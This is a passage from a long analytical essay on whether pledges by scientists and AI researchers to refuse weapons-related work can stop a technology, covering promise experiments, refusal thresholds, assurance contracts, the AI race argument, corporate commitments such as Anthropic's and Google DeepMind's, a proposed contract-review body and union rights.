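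Researchers have a strong position in theory, but their threat to leave is much weaker than the surveys would imply. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argued that researchers had won concessions from companies partly because so few people had their skills. He opened with advice from Demis Hassabis: "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet." If a company believed that 31 per cent of its researchers would follow that advice, it would have to take the threat very seriously. But managers who have watched several protests know roughly how many people actually leave.

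### Promises between two people

None of these surveys can show whether making a promise changes what people do. Economists and psychologists have tested that directly, in experiments using small sums of money.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports the best known experiment. Students in California played a game in anonymous pairs. The first player could opt out, and then each got $5. If she stayed in, the second player could either take $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid her $12 unless one particular face came up. The roll paid her $10 on average. A first player who ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether her partner had taken the $14 or made an unlucky roll.

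A second player who cares only about money takes the $14. The first player can foresee this, so she opts out, and they get $5 each when they could have expected about $10 each.

In some sessions the second player could first send the first player a message in his own words, and many used it to promise to roll. Although nothing enforced the promise, the share of second players who chose to roll rose from 44 to 67 per cent with messages, and the share of first players who stayed in rose from 56 to 74 per cent. In half the pairs with messages, the first player stayed in and the second rolled, compared with a fifth of the pairs without them. The experimenters decided who could send a message, so selection can't explain the difference.

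Each version had only about 45 pairs, and a third of the second players who could write a message still chose the $14. But the result counts against the tariff model's assumption that parties keep an agreement only if cheating brings a penalty. These players were anonymous, their partners couldn't catch them, and they could gain $4 by breaking a promise.

Charness and Dufwenberg attributed the effect to guilt about disappointing someone who expects something of you. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008), Vanberg tested another explanation, that people care about keeping their own word. After players had exchanged messages, he moved some of them to new partners, who had often received a promise from someone else and had similar expectations. Just under three-quarters of players kept a promise they had made themselves, but only a little over half treated a partner as well when someone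 else had made the promise.

Vanberg's result is relevant to promises made by companies. The engineers and managers who carry out a company's weapons policy have often made no promise themselves, and executives who join later inherit one that someone else made. If people feel bound mainly by their own promises, a company's list of things it won't build would bind these employees less than a pledge they had signed.

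### Ready-made promises and incomplete ones

The effect of a promise also depends on how people make it. In *Bare Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2010) repeated their game but let the second player send only a ready-made promise to roll, or nothing, instead of writing freely. The ready-made promise worked much less well, and players behaved almost as they had without any messages. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from earlier experiments and found that talking face to face raised cooperation by about 1.2 standard deviations, while written messages raised it by less than half a standard deviation.

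Most public pledges are ready-made promises that somebody else writes and the signatory signs on a website, usually without speaking to anyone relying on them. The 2018 autonomous weapons pledge worked this way for most of its signatories. The bird flu pause was closer to a conversation, because its organisers knew one another and negotiated the terms before signing. Unlike people who made promises in the laboratory experiments, a famous scientist who signs a pledge has a public reputation to lose.

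In larger groups, it matters whether everybody promises. In *Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation* (1988), Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes gave people in groups of seven $6 each. Each person could keep the money or give it up so that the other six shared $12. Some groups talked first, and many members promised to give. In groups where every member promised, people gave much more often. In the other groups, people who had promised were no more likely to give than people who hadn't.

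This may be the most discouraging result for partial pledges. Most of them leave out many of the people who could do the work, which gives signatories who notice this an excuse to break the pledge. A conditional pledge tries to recreate the unanimous group, but nobody knows whether signatories would feel they were unanimous if only eight laboratories in ten had signed.

### Pledging to avoid a shared disaster

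In another set of experiments, from research on climate change, players contribute to a common fund, and everyone loses money if the total falls short of a threshold.

*Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which groups of six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 as a group. If a group fell short, its members risked losing whatever they had kept. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would give in later rounds. When players started out equal, seven of ten groups reached the target with pledges and five of ten without. When some players started out richer, six of ten reached it with pledges and two of ten without. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. With so few groups,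 a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine even if pledges had no effect, so this is suggestive evidence that non-binding pledges help.

In these groups everyone knew where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, studied what happens when players don't know. They put students in groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth €0.10 each, ten chips worth €1 each and a separate €20. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. The players proposed a group target, pledged individual amounts, and then privately decided how much to give. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

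In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In another it could be any number from 100 to 200, and the players learned it only after contributing. The table shows what one player can expect to earn under these rules.

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten players give 15 chips | €32.50 | €25.00 |
| This player keeps back five €1 chips, the other nine give 15 | €22.25 | €29.00 |
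| Nobody gives anything | €16.00 | €16.00 |

With a known threshold, a player who holds back five chips triggers the disaster for everybody, including herself, and ends up €10.25 worse off. So once the players expect one another to give 15 chips, each has a selfish reason to do it, and a pledge helps mainly by letting the others know what to expect. With an uncertain threshold, holding back five chips raises the chance of disaster by only five percentage points. A player who does so ends up €4 better off on average, and the others have the same incentive.

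The students behaved much as this arithmetic would suggest. Groups that knew the threshold usually reached it, and they did about as well when they knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Groups that didn't know exactly where the threshold was still agreed on ambitious targets, but they pledged less than those targets required, contributed far less than they had pledged, and almost always failed to prevent the disaster.

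In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range within which the tipping point could fall. Groups with a narrow range often avoided the disaster and groups with a wide range hardly ever did, with a fairly sharp division between the two. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), they let players review one another's pledges. The reviews made targets and pledges more ambitious but had little effect on how much players contributed.

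### From the laboratory to a pledge

A clear line seems to help people keep to an agreement because everyone can see what crossing it would mean. The mirror-life scientists drew one by asking that nobody make a mirror bacterium at all. Signatories who worry about frontier AI have no such line, because each new model is a little more capable than the last and researchers disagree about which one would be too dangerous. A laboratory that trains the next model can tell itself that the risk has hardly changed. Judging by these games, disagreement over how bad a catastrophe would be matters less for a pledge than disagreement over the point at which it would occur.

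However, the players in the experiments gave up only a few dollars or euros. Belfield cites pre-2020 salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for AI specialists with little or no industry experience, and no experiment has tempted anyone with a sum on that scale.

The players also kept or broke their word within about an hour of giving it, whereas a scientist who signs a pledge with no end date has years in which to change jobs, forget the wording or change her mind. When researchers followed up scientists who had promised not to publish with Elsevier, 38 per cent of those they could check had published with it within four years.

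The games leave out competitors as well. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, everyone whose choice could cause the disaster was in the group, had made a pledge and stood to lose €15. A player could also make up for another's shortfall by giving more, but a laboratory that refuses to build a technology can't undo what another one builds. The other laboratory may not even be breaking a promise. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were among the companies that accepted similar ones, according to Fortune (2026), and none of them had promised Anthropic to refuse.

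## Theory: when refusing to build stops a technology

Refusals often fail because somebody else is willing to do the work. Some arithmetic shows how many people would have to refuse for a project to stop.

### How many people must refuse

Suppose a weapon needs 100 specialists and 2,000 people can do the work. The project can go ahead if 100 of them are willing, so a boycott stops it only if at least 1,901 refuse, which is just over 95 per cent. If 1,800 refuse, the organisers can announce that nine in ten specialists oppose the weapon, but the government still has 200 willing specialists, twice as many as it needs.

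If the weapon needs ten people and only thirty have the skill, stopping it takes 21 refusals, or 70% of the group, because twenty would still leave ten people to build it. Thirty people can also all know one another, as the organisers of the bird flu pause did.

In general, if a project needs K people from a pool of N, stopping it takes refusals from more than a 1 − K/N share of the pool. Refusals in the scarcest skill alone can stop a project that needs several. If the weapon needs both the 100 engineers and the ten experts, 21 experts can stop it by refusing, even if every engineer is willing. Turner reasoned similarly when he centered his campaign at Google on a few star researchers.

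Refusal can also fail because the number of people able to do the work grows. If 96 per cent of 2,000 people refuse, 80 are left, which is too few for the project. If the field doubles and the same share refuses, 160 are left and the project can start. Belfield cites estimates of the world's AI talent that run from 22,400 people to 300,000. Even at the lowest estimate, a project that needed any 100 of them would go ahead unless more than 99.5 per cent refused. Far fewer people could lead the training of a frontier model, so refusal by that group is more likely to stop a project.

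### Delay, higher pay and a second firm

A project short of people usually slows down before it stops. If the work divides evenly, a three-year project takes four years with 75 specialists instead of 100, but only three and a quarter years if the employer can train 25 newcomers during the first year. A delay helps refusers most when another event, such as a treaty or an election, is near.

The employer can also pay more. Suppose 1,950 of the 2,000 refuse at the usual salary of $200,000, and one refuser in twenty would accept for double. The higher salary brings in about 97 people, who together with the 50 already willing are more than enough. Doubling the pay of 100 staff costs an extra $20 million a year, a small sum for a large weapons programme. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, points out that morally controversial jobs often pay better because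 fewer people want them. Refusal therefore raises a project's labour costs, and it stops only the projects that cannot afford the increase.

Refusal inside one company has a further problem, which is that the customer can go elsewhere. If ten firms each employ 200 of the specialists and everyone at one firm refuses, 1,800 are still available. Switching firms takes time, though. Suppose the staff refuse one year into a three-year project, and a second firm needs six months to get started and can reuse half of the first firm's work. The weapon then arrives after four years instead of three. Project Maven followed roughly this course when Google left and other companies carried on, though nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

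### What a single refusal changes

Someone deciding whether to take a job has little reason to think about the other 1,999. She wants to know what will happen if she refuses, and often the employer will hire somebody else.

MacAskill illustrates this with a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she had not taken the job, a slightly less efficient doctor would have saved nine, so by taking it she saves only one more life a week. Likewise, an engineer who turns down a weapons job prevents only the difference between the work she would have done and the work her replacement does.

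The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, promoted this argument but later retreated from it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for presenting the argument too simply, at times as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. Employers often cannot find anyone else suitable at the same salary, and their first choice is likely to be better than the next candidate. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the employer fills the post, with somebody who gets 90 per cent as much done, the refusal removes on average 28 per cent of the work that the refuser would have done.

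A refuser's replacement may also leave another job unfilled. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, argues that one refusal sets off a chain of replacements, and that the refusal's total effect is the sum of the effects at each step. If the new engineer comes from another weapons laboratory, that laboratory now has a vacancy. If he comes from a hospital, the weapon still gets its engineer and patients are worse off. A refuser can seldom trace this chain, so confident claims that her refusal makes no difference are as hard to support as confident claims that it does.

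The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*, imagined a case in which refusing makes things worse. George, a chemist with a family and no job, is offered work on chemical weapons. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who counts only consequences would tell George to take it. Williams objected that this ignores a person's special responsibility for his own actions. On his view, George can have good reason to refuse even if refusing reduces no harm.

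MacAskill grants Williams's point about George but denies that integrity always requires refusal. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. To answer a different objection, that such jobs harm people, MacAskill cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler's case shows that a scrupulous person can sometimes do more good by taking such a job than by refusing it, but it is a poor guide for most weapons scientists, since few could work badly on purpose for years without being fired.

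### Why people who would refuse together do not refuse alone

An engineer might resign if it would stop the weapon, but not if she would lose her salary and the work would continue without her. If many of her colleagues feel the same way, they can all stay on a project that most of them want to end.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok analysed the same problem using the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. The table shows one resident's payoff under four arrangements. The numbers are Tabarrok's, except for the bonus of 50, which is illustrative.

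| Arrangement | Resident's choice | Others stay at home | Others help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Helps | −100 | 900 |
| | Stays at home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only with enough volunteers | Helps | 0 | 900 |
| | Stays at home | 0 | 950 |
| Work starts only if everybody agrees | Helps | 0 | 900 |
| | Stays at home | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody must agree, and volunteers get 50 if the plan fails | Helps | 50 | 900 |
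| | Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

With no arrangement among the residents, each one does better by staying at home, whatever the others do. If the others stay at home, her effort is wasted, and if they help, she gets the dike without working on it. Tabarrok separates these two problems by imagining a town where nobody would knowingly take advantage of a neighbour. Residents there still stay at home if they expect the others to, because nobody wants to work on a dike that won't be built.

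An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted effort, because it binds people only once enough others have agreed. A conditional pledge applies the same idea to refusing work. Engineers promise to resign once, say, 60 colleagues have made the same promise, and until then they keep their jobs. Each engineer can therefore safely reveal whether she would resign if enough others joined her.

This still leaves people tempted to let others make the sacrifice. Requiring everybody to agree removes that temptation, but then one person's refusal is enough to defeat the plan. The plan can also fail because people expect it to. They won't bother signing if it involves even a small inconvenience or risk, such as a walk to the town hall or a manager's suspicion.

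Tabarrok's remedy is to pay the people who signed if the contract falls short, which gives people who expect it to fail a reason to sign too. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he reports that these refund bonuses have since worked in laboratory experiments. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts* adds that bonuses offered only to early contributors worked best. In theory organisers never have to pay the bonus, but in practice they pay it about a third of the time.

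No pledge of abstention appears to have offered such a bonus. A donor could promise $5,000 to everyone who signs a pledge that gets too few signatures, but that would also attract people who have no intention of resigning. An engineer can sign a pledge and keep working anyway, whereas Tabarrok's residents have signed a contract and must pay once enough people have agreed.

### How a threshold pledge comes apart

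Suppose a company has 200 people on a project and needs 150. If 60 sign a conditional pledge and all of them leave, 140 remain and the project stops. The company can prevent this by offering ten signatories $1 million each to stay. The other 50 then resign without stopping the project, which the threshold was meant to avoid. Signatories who expect this have good reason not to resign first.

A higher threshold is safer. If the pledge binds only at 80 signatures, the company has to win back 30 people instead of ten, but the organisers must find 20 more signatories. Even 80 may be too few if people break their word. Among traceable, publishing signatories of the Elsevier boycott, 38 per cent broke their promise. At that rate, about 30 of the 80 would stay, about 50 would leave, and the company would have the 150 people it needs.

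Organisers must also decide who can see the names. A public list shows the signatories that the others are real, but it also shows the employer whom to pay or threaten. A lawyer could instead keep the names sealed until the threshold is reached, which protects people if the pledge fails. But then nobody can judge whether the other signatories are important or likely to leave.

OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that workers can threaten to quit on the necessary scale. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of the company's 770 employees, or 97 per cent, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman resigned. Altman was chief executive again within days. But the signatories risked unusually little by threatening to leave. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*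 (Jones, 2023) describes how the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce were already competing to hire them, whereas people who refuse a whole line of work have no such offers. The signatories also meant to go on building the same technology at Microsoft, so a mass departure would have left as many people working on it as before.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways to respond to an organisation in decline. As Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can improve an organisation by signalling that something is wrong, while voice is often harder and more stressful.

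A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most leave first and take their complaints with them. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railway stayed bad partly because its most dissatisfied customers had switched to lorries. A laboratory whose most worried researchers resign one by one may likewise end up with nobody left to object.

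Belfield used this distinction in 2020 to explain why AI researchers had won so many arguments with their employers. They could threaten to leave because companies struggled to replace them and could not run for long with very few staff. He also cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Companies that sell to the public were more sensitive to bad publicity than a government contractor such as Palantir.

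Researchers also had influence as a group because they were recognised experts who shared a culture and attended the same conferences. They raised their concerns before governments and companies had settled on their positions. Belfield thought managers and officials had expected to negotiate military AI between themselves and were surprised to find they needed the researchers' agreement too.

He expected some of these advantages to shrink. More people were training in AI, newcomers might not share the older researchers' values, and companies would depend less on rare skills as they moved from research to deploying finished systems. Confidentiality agreements and the lack of unions already weakened employees.

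Events since then have partly supported Belfield's view. Google's staff found it much harder to organise in 2026 than in 2018, and by 2026 the government had a settled position and was willing to punish a company that refused. But leading researchers are still expensive and hard to replace, and DeepMind's London employees are now seeking a union, which Belfield said the field lacked. AI systems are taking over some research work, though, which could make researchers who refuse easier to replace.

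The move to finished products may have reduced employees' leverage more than anything else. In 2018 the Pentagon needed Google's engineers to adapt software to its drone footage. By 2026 it wanted a general model that already existed. If everybody who built Gemini had resigned the day after the contract, the military would have lost later versions and support, but it could have kept using the model it had. Refusal is most effective before a technology exists, but that is also when people are least sure what they are refusing.

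### The race argument

Many AI developers argue that companies are in a position like George's, whose rival was more zealous than he was. They say that if a careful laboratory stops, less careful ones will build the technology anyway.

Whether the race argument is right depends on how the other laboratories respond when one drops out. Suppose a careful and a careless laboratory are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful AI system, and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if the careful one wins and 10 per cent if the careless one does. The overall risk is then 6 per cent. If the careful laboratory drops out and the other doesn't change its behaviour, the risk rises to 10 per cent, and the race argument is right. But the careless laboratory may be cutting corners because a rival is close behind. If it slowed down once it was alone, and its risk fell to 5 per cent, dropping out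 would reduce the overall risk. With these invented numbers, dropping out increases the risk only if the careless laboratory's risk would stay above 6 per cent without competition.

People in a race tend to be poor judges of whether their refusal to build would stop a technology. The Manhattan Project continued even after it turned out that Germany had no rival bomb project. AI companies know that their rivals are real, but they also profit from concluding that they should keep going.

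Anthropic dropped its conditional promise to pause development on 24 February 2026 because of the race argument. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

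Anthropic's new policy contains something close to a conditional pledge about models that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

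These conditions leave out the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. In that case, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay but doesn't promise one. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition has been met. Engineers face the same difficulty when they can't see which colleagues would really resign, and it is worse between companies that keep their work secret.

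Two days after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, knowing that its rivals would probably accept them. The refusal restricted what one customer could do with its models but left the company free to keep improving them. A company that thinks it can't stop developing a technology unless its rivals do too can apparently still refuse some uses of it on its own.

### Effects that do not depend on staffing

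A pledge might still matter even if employers replace everyone who refuses, for example by changing what people entering the field consider acceptable. Suppose the 2,000 specialists include 400 who would work on the weapon, and each year a tenth of all specialists retire and 200 newcomers replace them. Because of the pledge, only 4 per cent of newcomers are willing to work on it. After ten years about 190 willing people remain, and after 27 years the number falls below the 100 that the weapon needs, even if nobody resigns from the project.

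Norms can also weaken within that time. Japanese universities mostly avoided their defence ministry's research fund for years, until other funding shrank and the ministry widened its offer. A norm against a kind of work is probably easier to keep when people can make a good living without it.

Williams doubted that George's refusal would influence anyone, partly because it was not public enough and partly because other people's minds were probably already made up. A signed pledge is public, so the first reason doesn't apply to it. The second still applies to established scientists, but much less to students who have not yet chosen a field.

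A government that cannot judge a danger itself can also learn from a refusal. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a technology is seriously dangerous. She believes there is a 60 per cent chance that leading experts would give up their work on it if it were, and a 10 per cent chance if it weren't. If they do give it up, she should raise her estimate to 60 per cent. Signing an open letter is easier, so she might put the chance of one at 90 per cent if the danger were serious and 60 per cent if it weren't. A letter should then raise her estimate only to about 27 per cent. The refusal is more convincing because people seldom give up their work over a danger they doubt, even if others take their jobs. The minister will discount it if she thinks the experts object to her politics, as officials did with the Star Wars boycott.

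### What would favour each view

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employers can replace refusers | They fill the posts quickly, at the same pay, with equally good people | Posts stay empty, pay rises or the work falls behind |
| A careful developer's exit makes things worse | Its rivals keep up their pace and cut safety work | Its rivals slow down or adopt similar limits |
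| Many people would refuse if others did | Far more sign a conditional pledge than an unconditional one | Similar numbers sign both |
| Pledges change norms | Fewer newcomers take up the work than in a similar field without a pledge | Newcomers take it up as before, or as soon as money is short |
| Refusals inform governments | Officials' private papers cite the refusal as a reason for changing their minds | Officials already knew of the danger, or cite other reasons |

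The Star Wars programme received 3,000 proposals and had money for about 300, which supports the first view, at least on numbers. The evidence on quality is weaker, because most of it is remarks by people on one side or the other. The race argument is the hardest to test, because no leading AI developer has stopped and nobody has seen how its rivals would respond.

It would be much easier to test whether conditional pledges reveal hidden support. A union or survey team could ask a random half of a laboratory's staff whether they would sign an unconditional promise to refuse a certain project, and ask the other half whether they would sign the same promise if it took effect only once enough colleagues had signed. If 5 per cent agreed to the unconditional promise and 40 per cent to the conditional one, managers who had counted only public resignations would be underestimating opposition among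 their staff. Some of the 40 per cent would no doubt back out when the time came, so the survey would be a better measure of how many people are waiting for others to join them than of how many would leave.

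## Rules and contracts: what enforces a pledge

People are more likely to keep a promise when they face a penalty for breaking it. Someone has to be able to detect the breach and someone has to be able to impose the penalty, but scientists' pledges have seldom named anyone to do either. Enforcement has mostly depended on what colleagues, funders, employers and courts chose to do.

### Colleagues, professional codes and journals

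Only the signatory's colleagues enforce most pledges, by withholding invitations, joint work and respect if they hear of a breach. This worked against KAIST, a South Korean university, which gave foreign researchers an assurance about weapons within hours of their boycott. But colleagues punish unpredictably. Physicists shunned Edward Teller in 1954 for testifying against Oppenheimer at the hearing that led to the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance, although Teller's years of promoting the hydrogen bomb had strained friendships without ending them. No signatory of the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge appears to have lost a post or a prize because of an employer's military contracts.

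Professional bodies put such expectations in writing. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics tells members to avoid harm, but the heaviest penalty is expulsion, and people can write software without being members. A code has more force in a profession that requires a licence. In August 2015 the American Psychological Association barred psychologists from national security interrogations, after an outside inquiry found that its officials had colluded with the Pentagon to keep the earlier rules loose. Military psychologists need a state licence, which they could lose for breaching the code. By the end of the year the military had withdrawn psychologists from interrogation work at Guantánamo Bay, though it could still question prisoners without them.

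Journals and conferences can refuse to publish work that breaks a pledge. He Jiankui sent a paper on his gene-edited twins to *Nature* and *JAMA*, and neither published it, which denied him the scientific credit he wanted. But a refusal comes after the experiment, and it doesn't deter an engineer whose employer keeps the work secret.

### Funders' conditions

A funder can stop the money, but it often has to rely on the researcher to report a breach. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, passed money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth had to report immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH concluded that one experiment had exceeded that limit without a prompt report, and that a yearly progress report had arrived nearly two years late. EcoHealth disputed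 the first finding and blamed the NIH's reporting system for the second. The US health department suspended its funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 barred the group and its former president from federal money for five years. The ban was a severe penalty for an organisation that depends on grants, but it came more than five years after the experiment.

### Germany's civil clauses

Many German universities have a *Zivilklausel*, or civil clause, which commits their research to peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about seventy other institutions have followed. A clause covers everybody at the university, including people who would take defence money, but most clauses don't put anyone in charge of checking projects or set a penalty for violations. The Technical University of Darmstadt has stricter rules, which require researchers to consider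 whether a project fits the clause and allow an ethics committee to examine doubtful ones. Even there, the German constitution protects freedom of research, which limits a university's power to forbid a professor's project.

The nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where the Göttingen signatory Karl Wirtz ran a reactor institute, was required to work only for peaceful purposes. When the centre merged with the city's university in 2009, the state kept this requirement only for the former centre, although students had voted for a single clause covering the whole institution.

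Well-documented cases of a civil clause stopping a project are hard to find. A clause may still discourage people from proposing military work, which would leave no record.

State governments have moved against the clauses anyway. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to adopt one in 2014, but a new government dropped the requirement in 2019. Bavaria went further, and since August 2024 its universities may not restrict research to civilian use. The state can also require them to cooperate with the armed forces where national security demands it. Individual researchers can still turn down military projects, but their universities can no longer promise that all of them will. Few if any Bavarian universities had such a clause, so the law mainly prevents new ones. Opponents challenged it in Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025.

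### What Google promised DeepMind

A company that adopts its own principles usually also judges whether it has broken them. DeepMind's founders tried to avoid this problem when they sold the company to Google in January 2014.

According to Turner, Google promised that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that it would not go into weapons. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history, reports that Demis Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms, including that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. At the time of the sale, Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* relayed a report that an ethics board was a condition of the deal. The public learned of the board from a leak. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed, but The Guardian found that the company would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it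 had officially met.

DeepMind had also repeatedly promised never to share patients' health data with Google. MIT Technology Review's *Google's decision to absorb DeepMind's health division has sparked privacy fears* recounts how, in 2018, Google took over the division that ran DeepMind's app for British hospitals. The people who held the data now worked for Google, which weakened the promise without anyone having to break it openly.

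DeepMind's leaders spent the following years seeking a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. Google had paid for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so independence made little financial sense. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

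DeepMind's founders had real bargaining power only before they sold the company to Google, when they could have refused the money. After the sale, they worked for the company that had made them the promise. Nobody has published the terms, so other staff could not quote them, and it isn't clear that anyone could have taken Google to court. In February 2025 one of the founders, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the announcement that dropped Google's ban on AI for weapons.

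Hassabis later distrusted oversight boards because he doubted they would choose well under pressure. Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure, with company shares and friendships at stake and nobody watching. The 2014 board's history is not good evidence for either view, since no outsider knows whether it ever had a decision to make.

### Contract terms

A company can write limits into its contract with a customer, and sue or switch off the service if the customer breaks them. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Journalists had reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft, which says it does not look at its customers' content, had not discovered this itself.

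That would be much less likely to happen with Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, because neither Google nor a journalist can easily see what happens on the network, and the wording on weapons doesn't bind the customer. Anthropic insisted on terms that did, and the government blacklisted it. A customer that powerful can punish a supplier for enforcing a contract.

### Turner's review body

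Turner designed his proposal to Google, which he later published as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, to make a company's principles hard to drop quietly. Under its two standards, the company's AI would not go into a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person made an independent judgment about each attack, and government agencies would not use it on bulk data to profile people they had no specific reason to investigate. The company could still sell AI for missile defence, logistics and translation.

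A review body of seven senior people would check contracts against these standards. At least four would come from AI research, two from government sales teams, and one from outside AI, such as a lawyer who knows the laws of war. Members from the sales teams would not review their own deals. Two or three members would have security clearance and would tell the others, in unclassified terms, whether a secret project complied.

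The body would have ten business days to review a risky contract before anyone signed it, and could extend the review by another ten. That four-week maximum would have fitted into the two months between OpenAI's Pentagon deal and Google's, but it would have been too slow for an ultimatum like the three-day one Anthropic received. Low-risk contracts could go ahead at once and be reviewed within 15 business days.

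The body could not block a contract. It would report a breach to the chief scientist within two business days, and the chief scientist or the chief executive could proceed anyway by explaining why in writing. The draft is inconsistent about whether the explanation has to come before the contract goes ahead or within 30 days. Once a year, everybody in the company's AI units would receive a report of how many contracts were reviewed, how many failed and how often leaders had overruled the body, but not the findings themselves. To weaken or dissolve the body, the company would have to give the same employees 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved breaches.

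Two other provisions had more force. The company needed the body's approval to remove its monitoring and shut-off tools from a risky deployment. On networks cut off from the company, it would supply only narrow models for tasks such as translation. This would probably have ruled out the agreement that Google signed. Under the draft, any employee could also ask whether their project complied, and if leaders had overruled a finding against it, the company could not require that person to keep working on it.

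The chief scientist would appoint all seven members of the body, choose the chair, receive the findings and be the only person able to remove a member early. Turner gave the chief scientist these powers because he was counting on Jeff Dean and wanted the plan to depend on as few people as possible. He proposed over lunch that Dean head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis had the proposal sent for evaluation, but only relatively junior staff reviewed it, according to Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*.

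In August Dean left, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis would also become chief scientist of Google's parent company. Turner had planned for a departure by passing the chief scientist's powers to the body's chair. His draft doesn't settle whether a new chief scientist would get them back, and a company that wanted to get rid of the body would surely have argued that Hassabis did.

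If leaders ignored the body, the only consequence would be how staff reacted to a number in a yearly report. Google's staff reacted weakly to the Pentagon deal itself, though partly because many of them didn't know about it, and they would have learned of it from the report.

### Unions and the right to refuse

Employees are harder to punish when they refuse work as a group. In 1974 union members at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to overhaul engines for the Chilean air force, whose jets had bombed the presidential palace during the 1973 coup. The engines sat in crates outside the factory until 1978, when somebody took them away at night. The workers had no written right to refuse and relied on the strength of their union.

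The DeepMind staff who want a union are asking for a written "right of moral refusal" and an independent ethics oversight body, among their demands listed in the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that when an employer turns down voluntary recognition, the two sides have 20 working days for talks, which they can extend, before the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. The DeepMind unions applied to the committee in November. If it orders a ballot, the union needs more yes votes than no votes, according to Steinhorn.

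Winning the vote would not give staff the right to refuse work. Under the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, an employer that the committee compels to recognise a union only has to negotiate about "pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to cover more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is already relying on this limit. The company is right on the wording of the Act.

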